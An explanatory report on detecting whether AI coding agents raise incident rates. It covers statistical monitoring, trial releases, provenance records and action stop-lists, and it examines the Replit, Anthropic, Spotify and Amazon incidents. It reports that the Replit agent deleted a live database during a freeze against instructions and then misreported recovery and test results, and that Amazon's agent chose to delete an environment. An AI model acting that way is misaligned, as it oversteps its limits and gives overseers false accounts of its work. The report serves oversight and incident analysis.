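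Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, without which the single-program average would have been about 173. Buying agents from several suppliers therefore offers some protection, but a company can't assume that they will fail independently. The programs were also all versions of one small program with a fixed specification, so the overlap in failures may differ elsewhere.

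*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that overlap is a particular problem when one model writes both the code and the tests. Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault and independent tests catch 80% of them, so that 1% of changes reach production with a fault. Now suppose half the faults come from a misreading of the task that is also in the tests. The tests catch none of those faults and 80% of the others, so 3% of changes reach production with a fault. The test results would not reveal the difference, because all the tests pass.

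Asking the same model to check its work repeatedly adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. A different model may do better. When Anthropic investigated a bug that had passed its reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 found it in the original change and the older Opus 4.6 did not, though this was only one bug and the engineers already knew it was there. For changes to important services, it is safer for a person to write at least the tests that define correct behaviour.

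### Why good averages are not enough

Studies of individual changes by agents are fairly reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular open-source Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. But the agents mainly did repetitive, well-defined work, so the comparison may favour them. Samples of this size would also miss a difference between rates of 2% and 2.6% about three times in four.

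These averages don't measure whether an agent can do the same task every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy improved much more than reliability did, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it on every run. Rewording a request also changed some models' results considerably. The tasks covered general assistance and customer service, so the scores don't directly apply to running servers. Still, a company should repeat its acceptance tests, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will probably pass a single run but will pass five in a row only about a third of the time.

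Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare but severe failures. Such failures can account for most of the harm. Suppose 2% of a company's agent tasks fail in a way that takes one hour to fix, and one task in 10,000 destroys data that takes 2,000 hours to rebuild. Averaged over all tasks, the common failures take 0.02 hours of repair work per task and the rare one takes 0.2 hours. Yet the company has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 tasks without seeing the rare failure.

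The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record. If each task has a probability p of a severe failure, the chance of none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 tasks without a severe failure, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. That is three times its original rate of severe incidents. Showing that agents are no worse than 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tasks, or six weeks at 500 a week, and the company has to start again if the supplier changes the model.

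The rule also assumes that tasks fail independently. If a severe failure would come from a fault shared by a whole batch, 1,000 tasks run in ten batches count as only ten trials. The exact upper bound is then a severe failure in 26% of batches. A chart of failure rates cannot protect a company against a rare, very large failure, because the first one may do all the damage before there is a rate to plot.

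### A design in layers

The company can combine several kinds of protection, each suited to failures of a different size and speed. The figures in this table are approximate, and the sections below explain where they come from.

| Layer | Data | Threshold | Expected delay | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record of origin | Agent, model version and batch for every change | One incomplete record | None, as the release system refuses the change | Head of the release platform |
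| Single-event stop | Agents' commands and permissions | One event on a fixed list | Seconds | Engineer on call |
| Trial release | Failed requests under the new and old versions | A score of +4.5 | 6 hours, if failures double | Owner of the service |
| Daily chart | Rollbacks and human corrections of agents' changes | CUSUM of 26 | 7 working days, if they double | Lead of the team running the agents |
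| Weekly chart | All incidents per deployment | CUSUM of 55 | 21 weeks in case B | Head of reliability |
| Withheld access | Incidents after similar tasks with and without agents | A quarterly estimate, with its range | 20 months for a 30% difference | Engineering director |

The company should name a person and a deputy in the last column, because an agent can work overnight and at weekends.

### A record of what made each change

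Every other layer depends on knowing where a change came from. Researchers usually have to infer this from traces. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, for example, identified agents' pull requests by features such as branch names and a line crediting the agent as co-author, but users can switch such marks off, as Robbes and colleagues note. A company has more control, because its release system can attach the record automatically and refuse any change without one. The record should contain:

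- the agent and the version of the tool that runs it
- the exact, dated version of the model, and its settings
- the batch and the instructions for the task
- the person who approved the change, if anyone did
- whether the same model also wrote the tests
- a link to the log of the agent's actions, which the agent can't edit

It is easy to forget to record which model version an agent was running. Spotify tags its agents' commits and collects traces of their work. It also designed its tool to allow switching between agents and models, and has switched several times. A single failure rate for "the agent" across those switches would combine results from several different systems.

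Provenance also limits the damage after an incident. If one change in a batch of 100 fails, the company can find the other 99 at once and check them for the same mistake. When several agents work in sequence, the record should cover each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study of such a chain, in which a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

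### Stopping after one event

In July 2025, an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database while he was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent's messages then wrongly stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it manually. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit*, the agent had reportedly also produced false test results and invented data.

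A control chart would have been useless here because one deletion in a few hundred operations is a tiny failure rate, and the harm was complete before anyone could count it. The freeze was evidently only an instruction that nothing in the database enforced. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation is the strongest of these measures because an agent without access to live data can't delete it, whatever its model generates.

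If agents need access to production, the company should list the actions that will immediately stop an agent. Reasonable entries include deleting a live table, changing more than 1,000 customer records in one operation, turning off a backup or an alert, and widening the agent's own permissions. A single such action should trigger the stop because none are expected in normal work. A separate program has to enforce the stop by blocking the command or revoking the agent's credentials.

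The stop should apply to every agent using the same model for the same type of task, since the others may make the same mistake. The on-call engineer should then read the command log and check the backups directly, because the agent's explanation of what happened is generated text and can be wrong. In Lemkin's case, the agent was wrong about whether the deleted data could be restored. Restarting should require the service owner's approval, so that a tired engineer doesn't just dismiss the alert.

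False stops are also a problem. If one in 200 agent changes is harmless but triggers the list, the company will have two or three unnecessary interruptions a week, and people will soon start approving them without looking. The company should then narrow the list or take the relevant permission away from agents.

### Trial releases

A trial release (often called a canary release) sends a small share of traffic to the new version while the old one handles the rest. Suppose a service receives 100 requests a second and normally fails on 0.1% of them. The company sends 1% of users to the new version and compares them with another random 1% who stay on the old one. If the new version is equally good, each group will produce half of the failures. If it fails twice as often, its group will produce two thirds of them.

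A sequential test can check this after every failure. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts one, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to detect when an agent has become worse. In the company's version, each failure in the new group adds 0.29 to a score, and each failure in the old group subtracts 0.41. Each amount is the logarithm of the ratio between the failure's probabilities under the two explanations. The company withdraws the new version if the score reaches +4.5 and accepts it if the score falls to −2.3.

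These limits give about a 1% chance of withdrawing a version that is equally good and a 10% chance of accepting one that fails twice as often. On average, the test catches the bad version after 68 failures, or about six hours, and clears an equally good one after 38 failures, or about five hours. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 112 failures in either case. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so if a user retries the same broken request ten times, that should count as one failure.

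A service with one request a second would need 100 times as long, or nearly four weeks. A trial of a change that affects many small components is better run across components. In a migration of 2,000 components, agents could change 20 on the first day, 200 on the second and the rest on the third. If none of the first 20 fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After 200 without a failure, the upper limit is about 1.5%. The early components should include old and unusual ones, because a sample of the easiest components could miss a mistake that breaks all the others.

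Trial releases protect users only if the harm stays inside the trial. A new version that corrupts a shared database can harm everyone even if it receives only 1% of the traffic. A trial that small would also not have revealed the fault in the July Windows update behind Microsoft's November outage, because the update caused trouble only under heavy load.

### Daily corrections

People often correct an agent's change without opening an incident record. They may rewrite part of it, reverse it or finish the job themselves. Suppose this happens to 8% of agent changes at the invented company, or eight in each daily batch of 100. If the rate doubles and the corrections are independent of each other, a daily CUSUM chart with a reference value of 12 will signal after about two working days. If they have a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 2.7 to 6.6, and the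 chart needs a threshold of about 26 and takes roughly seven working days to signal.

By the usual formula, this threshold gives a false alarm about once in 700 working days. False alarms will probably be several times more frequent than that, because a single bad batch can bring the total most of the way to the threshold. The company should set the final threshold by simulating its own past batches. It should also check how many changes reviewers read, because if they stop reading, corrections will fall even if the agents get worse.

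### How Anthropic missed a decline for weeks

In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the first, which began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) says detailed reports from users helped to identify and isolate the bugs.

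Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

The early fault would have been very hard to detect from the average rate of bad answers. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, but 20% are bad when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate rises only to 5.12%. Detecting that reliably would take about half a million graded answers from before the change and as many from after it. At the fault's peak, the rate would be 7.4%, and about 1,600 answers from each period would be enough. But an engineer who compared the two types of server directly would need only about 70 answers from each. Recording which system handled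 each request can therefore be far more useful than grading more answers.

A company can also look for signs that its agents are making mistakes and recovering from them. If an agent still finishes its tasks but needs twelve attempts at a step that used to take four, something has changed, even though the success rate is the same.

In March and April 2026, Anthropic was again slow to detect a problem. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about its coding agent to three changes: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. The bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by the company's own staff, and it stayed in the product for 15 days. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like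 a vague general decline.

The problem was in the software around the model, so none of the three changes affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. A company that logged only the model version would have seen no change, so the record of origin should also include the tool's version and settings.

### Model updates as known change dates

Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name, or alias, that points to whichever version is current. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine suppliers and found that all offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each alias pointed to. The company should request a dated version where it can and log the name the supplier returns. These steps are not a guarantee, because no supplier gave outsiders a way to verify that the model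 it was serving was the one described in its safety documents.

Providers do seem to make unannounced changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 models at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter as a prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words or word fragments. At one provider, Fireworks, they detected nine changes across 14 models, or about 2.2 per model per year. Some may have been software or hardware changes that made no practical difference. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per model at the time, but only 23% of the models they could reach through a large gateway returned the necessary probabilities.

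A more widely applicable check is to run a fixed set of tasks every day and after every update. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between two versions. Suppose the old model passes 450 of 500 tasks and the new one passes 455. The total has improved, but the new model may have failed 22 tasks that the old one passed and passed 27 that the old one failed. The outcome has then changed for 49 tasks, or 9.8%, and the 22 new failures are worth reading. Because agents' results vary between runs, the company should also run the old version twice. If 6% of outcomes differ between those two runs, most of the 9.8% is ordinary variation.

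*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its supplier releases a new version, until the agent passes its checks again and has a new behavioural baseline. This is sensible for an agent that can restart servers or change customer data, but excessive for one that only updates documentation. Either way, the company should keep the old baseline on its incident charts so that it notices if each new version is slightly worse than the last.

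When a model update is announced, the company knows the date and doesn't have to work out from its data when a change occurred. It can learn more by moving a random half of its agent tasks to the new model and leaving the rest on the old one for a few weeks. If the new model doubled the rate of corrections from 8% to 16%, this comparison would probably show the increase within a week if failures were independent, or within about three weeks if they had a correlation of 0.05. During the comparison, a fault in the new model could affect at most half the tasks.

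### Withholding agents from some tasks

Once every team uses agents, the company has no natural comparison group. It can create one by randomly selecting a fifth of the tasks suitable for agents and giving them to engineers who work without agents. The selection has to happen after someone has listed a task as suitable but before anyone chooses who will do it. Urgent repairs should be excluded from the selection.

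At 500 suitable tasks a week, 100 would go to people. If the agents' changes failed at 2.6% and the people's at 2%, the company would need about ten months to detect the difference, or 20 months with a correlation of 0.05. Detecting a difference of the same proportion in rollbacks and corrections, such as 10.4% against 8%, would take about five months. If each task takes an engineer an hour, the arrangement would also occupy two or three people full time.

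This is far too slow for an early warning, but unlike the faster layers, it provides a continuing estimate of how agents compare with people on the same kind of work. It also keeps engineers in practice for when a single-event stop takes every agent offline. A small company may reasonably decide the estimate isn't worth the cost, or withhold agents only from the services where a failure would do the most harm. The comparison also won't detect any harm from overloaded reviewers.

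## Deciding whether AI caused an alarm

Suppose the invented company's weekly CUSUM chart raises an alarm. The chart still uses a threshold of 16 because agents do little of the work so far. In the eight weeks since the shift seems to have begun, the company made 6,400 deployments and recorded 166 incidents, compared with the 128 expected at the old failure rate of 2%. AI tools write about half of the company's changes, and several people are already sure that the tools caused the 38 extra incidents.

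### Narrowing down the rise

An engineer should start with the quickest checks, because one of them may explain the alarm within a morning. The engineer first looks for duplicate tickets and for any fault that opened a separate ticket in every team it affected, then compares the tickets with the automatic record of failed requests. If new ticket-writing software raised the share of incidents recorded from 80% to 88%, it would account for about 13 of the 38. The chart already adjusts for the number of deployments but not for their size, so the engineer also checks whether deployments have grown larger.

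If most of the excess remains, the next step is to split it by type of change. For simplicity, all four types in this table had a baseline failure rate of 2%.

| Type of change | Deployments | Incidents expected | Incidents recorded | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security patches | 600 | 12 | 27 | 15 |
| AI-written features and fixes | 2,800 | 56 | 70 | 14 |
| Hand-written features and fixes | 2,600 | 52 | 60 | 8 |
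| Configuration | 400 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Security patches make up 9% of the deployments and nearly 40% of the excess. Without them, the CUSUM's running total would have been about 6 instead of 19, and the chart would not have signalled. The other three types of deployment still had 139 incidents when 116 were expected, which is more than chance usually produces, so the patches may not be the only cause.

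Splitting incidents by service and team works the same way but is easier to misread. Each of the company's forty teams can expect about 3.2 incidents in eight weeks. Even if nothing has changed, at least one team has about a 50% chance of having eight or more. A high count is a good reason to read that team's incident reports first, but on its own it is weak evidence against the team or its tools.

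Here, 2.5% of AI-written changes failed, compared with 2.3% of hand-written ones. The 95% range for the difference runs from 0.6 percentage points in favour of the AI-written changes to 1.0 point against them, so eight weeks of data isn't enough to tell which kind fails more often. The engineer also has to adjust for task difficulty, since routine tasks tend to go to the AI.

### Rival explanations

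Each plausible cause should leave its own pattern in the records.

| Explanation | Where the additional incidents should appear | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty AI-written code | In AI-written changes, among tasks of similar difficulty | Hand-written changes got worse by as much |
| Overloaded reviewers | In all changes, mostly in teams with long review queues | Teams with light review loads got worse too |
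| Staff cuts | In teams that lost people, with slower repairs | Fully staffed teams got worse too |
| Traffic growth | In the busiest services, at peak hours | Failures came at quiet times |
| A supplier's failure | In services that use the supplier, within the same few minutes | The supplier's other customers had no trouble |
| Security patches | In upgrades that followed a public security alert | The rise began before the alert |

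More than one explanation can be true at once. The company should write down the patterns it expects before looking at the split data, because afterwards almost any pattern will seem to fit a favourite theory.

Staff cuts are the hardest cause to separate from AI, because a company may cut jobs while it is introducing the tools, and partly because of them. Hanna and Muldowney argue in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that companies trying to produce more code with fewer people lose knowledge of their older systems and put off maintenance. They think this explains recent outages better than faulty AI-written code does. They offer no incident data, but the mechanism is plausible, and a company can test it by checking whether incidents rose most in services that had lost experienced engineers. If the company cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work, any resulting harm to reliability is also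 an effect of AI adoption. Removing the tools without rehiring would then probably make reliability worse.

### Failures without a faulty AI-written line

AI tools can also cause incidents in code that people wrote, by overloading reviewers. Suppose 5% of the company's changes contain a serious fault when they reach a reviewer, and reviewers catch 60% of those faults. The faults they miss cause 2% of all changes to fail in production. If a large volume of AI-written changes lowers the share they catch to 48%, the failure rate rises to 2.6%. This is case B, even though neither the AI nor the engineers write worse code than before.

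An incident review that assigns cause by who wrote the faulty line will both overcount and undercount the failures caused by AI adoption. If AI writes half of the 800 weekly deployments, the review will attribute 10.4 of the 20.8 weekly incidents to AI. About eight of those would have happened at the old failure rate no matter who wrote the changes. The review will also attribute all 10.4 failures of hand-written changes to human error, although 2.4 of them happened only because reviewers were overloaded.

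To look for this effect, the company can compare hand-written changes approved on a reviewer's busy days with those approved on quiet days in the same team. Busy days may also have more difficult releases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Hall points out that adding approvers would lengthen the queue without making anyone better informed. Hall instead recommends smaller pull requests, each with a description of what behaviour changed, what happens if a service it depends on fails, and how the team will notice and undo a mistake.

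### Spotify's diagnosis

Spotify reached a similar view of its own problems in September 2026. Its monthly merged changes had more than doubled, according to InfoQ. Singer, who heads technology there, says upload processing, automated maintenance, spare computing capacity and the mobile app came under strain. Singer blames the pace of change inside the company and across the industry, and explicitly excludes poor AI-written code from the causes.

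The measurements in the account mostly concern scale and the course of particular incidents. Spotify processes more than 500,000 new songs, videos, podcasts and audiobooks a day. In the podcast delay of 24 June, it could measure how much throughput a scheduling bug had cost and how late episodes appeared. The changes it made follow the mechanism of each failure:

- For uploads, it now monitors the whole path to publication, gives batch jobs a lower priority and has more capacity.
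- For automated maintenance, it is strengthening its checks, expanding its capacity for rollbacks and scheduling changes for hours when the team that owns the service is at work.
- For computing shortages, it doubled the reserved capacity at the edge of its network after an incident in May. When a region fails, it now accepts that less important services may have to go without.

Singer reports that individual releases of an app can look healthy while small regressions accumulate. If each of twenty releases raised the crash rate by 1%, no single comparison would cause concern, but the total rise would be 22%. As with the control charts, comparing each release with a fixed baseline from before the AI tools would reveal the increase.

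This is a better diagnosis than a general verdict on AI, because engineers can act on every item without knowing who wrote which line. It is weaker as evidence that AI-assisted code is no worse than other code, because tracing a few incidents to ordinary causes doesn't show how often AI-assisted changes fail compared with others. Spotify would need failure rates for similar tasks to settle that. Even if the faster pace of change caused the incidents, AI tools could still be partly responsible, since they are a large part of the reason the pace rose.

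### Two disputes at Amazon

Labels such as "caused by AI" are unreliable partly because people use them to answer different questions. In December 2025, a system that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to examine their costs was down for 13 hours. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. They also described an earlier disruption involving another AI tool.

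Amazon attributes the December event to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon told Rosner-Uddin that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

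The second dispute concerns Amazon's online shop, which had several outages in early March 2026, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note said junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that according to the newspaper, which had seen both versions of the note, someone removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Several engineers instead blamed job cuts, which they said had left their units with more urgent incidents each day.

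Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon has updated its internal guidance to prevent similar mistakes. The company described the outages as unrelated, and the meeting as a routine weekly review that had nothing to do with AWS. It denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI and disputed that job cuts had increased outages.

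The two sides disagree about several facts, including the approval rule, but much of their argument is about what counts as a cause. When an engineer acts on an AI tool's bad advice, the engineer has made an error and the tool has contributed to the outage. The engineer could have read the same outdated wiki without AI, but nobody can know whether that would have led to the same outage. In the December case, broad permissions and a missing second approval would also have been dangerous with a careless person, but a person might not have chosen to delete the environment.

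Amazon also has reason to play down AI's role in an outage, because it sells the AI coding tool Kiro and had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Employees who dislike the target or fear for their jobs may be quick to blame the tools. An analyst counting AI-related incidents could have reached opposite conclusions about the same outages, depending on which version of the briefing note they used.

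Public databases can present a disputed cause as fact. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, blames inadequate review of AI-generated code for failures in both Amazon's shop and AWS. Amazon denies both claims. A rise in the number of such entries may reflect more news coverage of AI.

A company should therefore replace the single label with a few factual questions in every incident review:

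- Did an AI tool write the lines that failed?
- Did anyone act on an AI tool's advice?
- Did an agent carry out the action, and with whose permissions?
- How many changes had the reviewer already handled that day?
- Which safeguard would have stopped the same action by a person?

Logs can supply most of the answers, and a yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. Answering the last question usually leads to the remedy, as it did in Amazon's response. The company also needs the answers for incidents that didn't involve AI, so that it can tell whether a busy reviewer or a missing approval is unusual. In October, Terkowitz (2026) announced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that Amazon's guideline for engineers now stresses outcomes over the tools they use. Judging engineers by outcomes is reasonable, but an incident record still needs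 to name the tool.

### Seven outages in about five days

The same problem arises on a larger scale when several organisations have failures around the same time. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, so many well-known systems failed that people suspected a cyberattack or AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists seven organisations, and the stated causes of their failures have little in common.

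| Organisation | Date | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 12 November | A dormant defect in an update from the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | Replacement of old copper wire |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | An unspecified technical fault |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | An unspecified technical fault |
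| National Security Agency | 17 November | Maintenance, which an official linked to security patches |

Failures can have ordinary causes, as the aviation failure did. According to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), new fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. Flights across the country stopped for more than four hours.

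Officials and the companies found no evidence of a common cause or an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told members of Congress that the outages were separate and connected with maintenance and technical changes. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) describes a television interview in which the homeland security secretary said that nothing linked the events, but then repeated an unnamed technician's belief that AI was responsible.

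Seven failures so close together look too many to be a coincidence. Suppose that major outages happen independently and average two every five days. The Poisson distribution then gives a probability of only 0.0045 for seven or more in a given five-day window. But nobody chose this window in advance. A year contains 73 separate windows of five days, and the chance that at least one of them has seven or more is

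1 − (1 − 0.0045)^73 ≈ 28%

Even this estimate is too low, because people notice a cluster of failures whichever day it starts. If the windows can overlap, the chance is more than half. The result also depends heavily on the assumed average.

| Average outages per five days | Seven or more in a given window | Seven or more in at least one of 73 windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 28% |
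| 3 | 3.4% | 92% |

No one has a reliable figure for the average, since it depends on what counts as a major outage. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) includes the software company Workday, which would bring the count to eight. The JPMorgan Chase bug also delayed transactions at other banks, so it could count as one outage or several. After the first few failures, journalists were probably quicker to report small ones as well. United's outage lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). The cluster could easily be chance, but this calculation can't show that it was.

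### Patches for flaws that AI found

The outages could also be separate failures that a common factor made more likely everywhere. The best candidate is a surge of security patches. In recent months, AI tools have found thousands of software flaws, including serious ones in the widely used programming languages PHP and Java. Organisations have to fix such flaws before attackers exploit them, and Deutscher notes that having less time to prepare a patch increases the risk of human error.

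The evidence for this route is strongest at the National Security Agency. Clayton said that some systems there had not come back up after patching that followed October's PHP alert. The evidence for the other six is much weaker. Replacing copper wire isn't a security patch, and two of the companies gave no specific cause. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that Microsoft did not immediately explain what its summer update was for. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

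Patching matters for diagnosis because it also affects organisations that have never adopted AI tools. The invented company's 27 incidents from security patches could have happened even if no engineer had used an assistant, but in a before-and-after comparison they would look like harm from the tools. Comparing teams with and without the tools would remove most of this effect, because both have to install the same patches. AI might have caused such an incident in a broad sense, but taking AI tools away from the engineers wouldn't prevent the next one.

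Delaying all patches would be dangerous too. Google has reported that attackers use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes. A company should instead install urgent patches on a small share of its machines first and keep a tested way to undo them, even if it can wait only an hour before moving on to more machines.

The most useful addition to public data for judging the next cluster would be a register of major outages with a fixed threshold for inclusion, such as the number of users affected multiplied by the hours lost. If two outages qualified every five days, the register would gain about 146 entries a year, enough to estimate the average outage rate to within about 16%. Each entry should give the start and end times, the change that caused the failure, the date of that change, and whether it was a security patch. A fault that affects several companies should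 have only one entry.

Researchers would also need to know how many patches each organisation installs and how much it uses AI. A count of failed patches alone can't show whether patching has become riskier. If outages rose equally among heavy AI users and non-users in the weeks after large security alerts, patching would be a more likely explanation than AI-written code. The EU already requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, so compulsory reporting is feasible.

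Hanna and Muldowney doubt that private companies will publish their findings. Microsoft did publish a detailed report on its November outage, but if reporting is voluntary, companies with embarrassing explanations will probably report less often.

### Acting before the cause is certain

The invented company can't wait for all this evidence, but it can decide in advance what evidence each response requires.

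| Response | Evidence that justifies it | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | One alarm | Gives an engineer a few days for the checks above |
| Slow the rollout | The excess survives the checks on data and exposure, and no rival explains most of it | Gives no further teams the tools and makes releases smaller |
| Restrict agents | The rise is concentrated in agents' changes or in overloaded reviews, or an agent takes a forbidden action | Requires a person's approval, limits daily changes and removes access to production |
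| Roll back | A fair comparison shows more harm than benefit, or a severe failure could recur | Withdraws the tool or returns to an earlier version of it |

Engineers should undo a faulty deployment at once rather than treat this as one of these steps. A forbidden action justifies going straight to restriction.

The company can roughly calculate how sure it must be that AI is the cause before taking each step. Suppose an ordinary incident takes ten hours of work. In case B, the added risk per change causes 4.8 incidents a week, or 48 hours of work. Suppose also that requiring approval for agents' changes to important services takes 15 hours a week and would prevent all of this harm if agents were the cause. Requiring approval is then worthwhile if the company thinks there is at least a 31% chance that agents are the cause. Withdrawing every AI tool would lose the company 1,500 hours of output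 a week if the 300 additional weekly deployments are each worth five hours of work. Even if the tools caused all 10.8 incidents added since the baseline, withdrawing them would save only 108 hours a week. Ordinary incidents alone would not justify withdrawing the tools, though a real risk of losing customer data might.

If the alarm was false, the next weeks will average about 16 incidents whatever the company does, and managers may wrongly credit the new restriction. The company can avoid this mistake by imposing a precautionary restriction on a random half of the services where both restricting and not restricting are acceptably safe. With equal halves and Poisson counts, it would need about 20 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in case B. Rollbacks and urgent fixes should give an earlier indication.

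The restriction should have a review date from the start. If the restricted services do no better by then, the company should lift the restriction and return to the explanations it has not yet ruled out.
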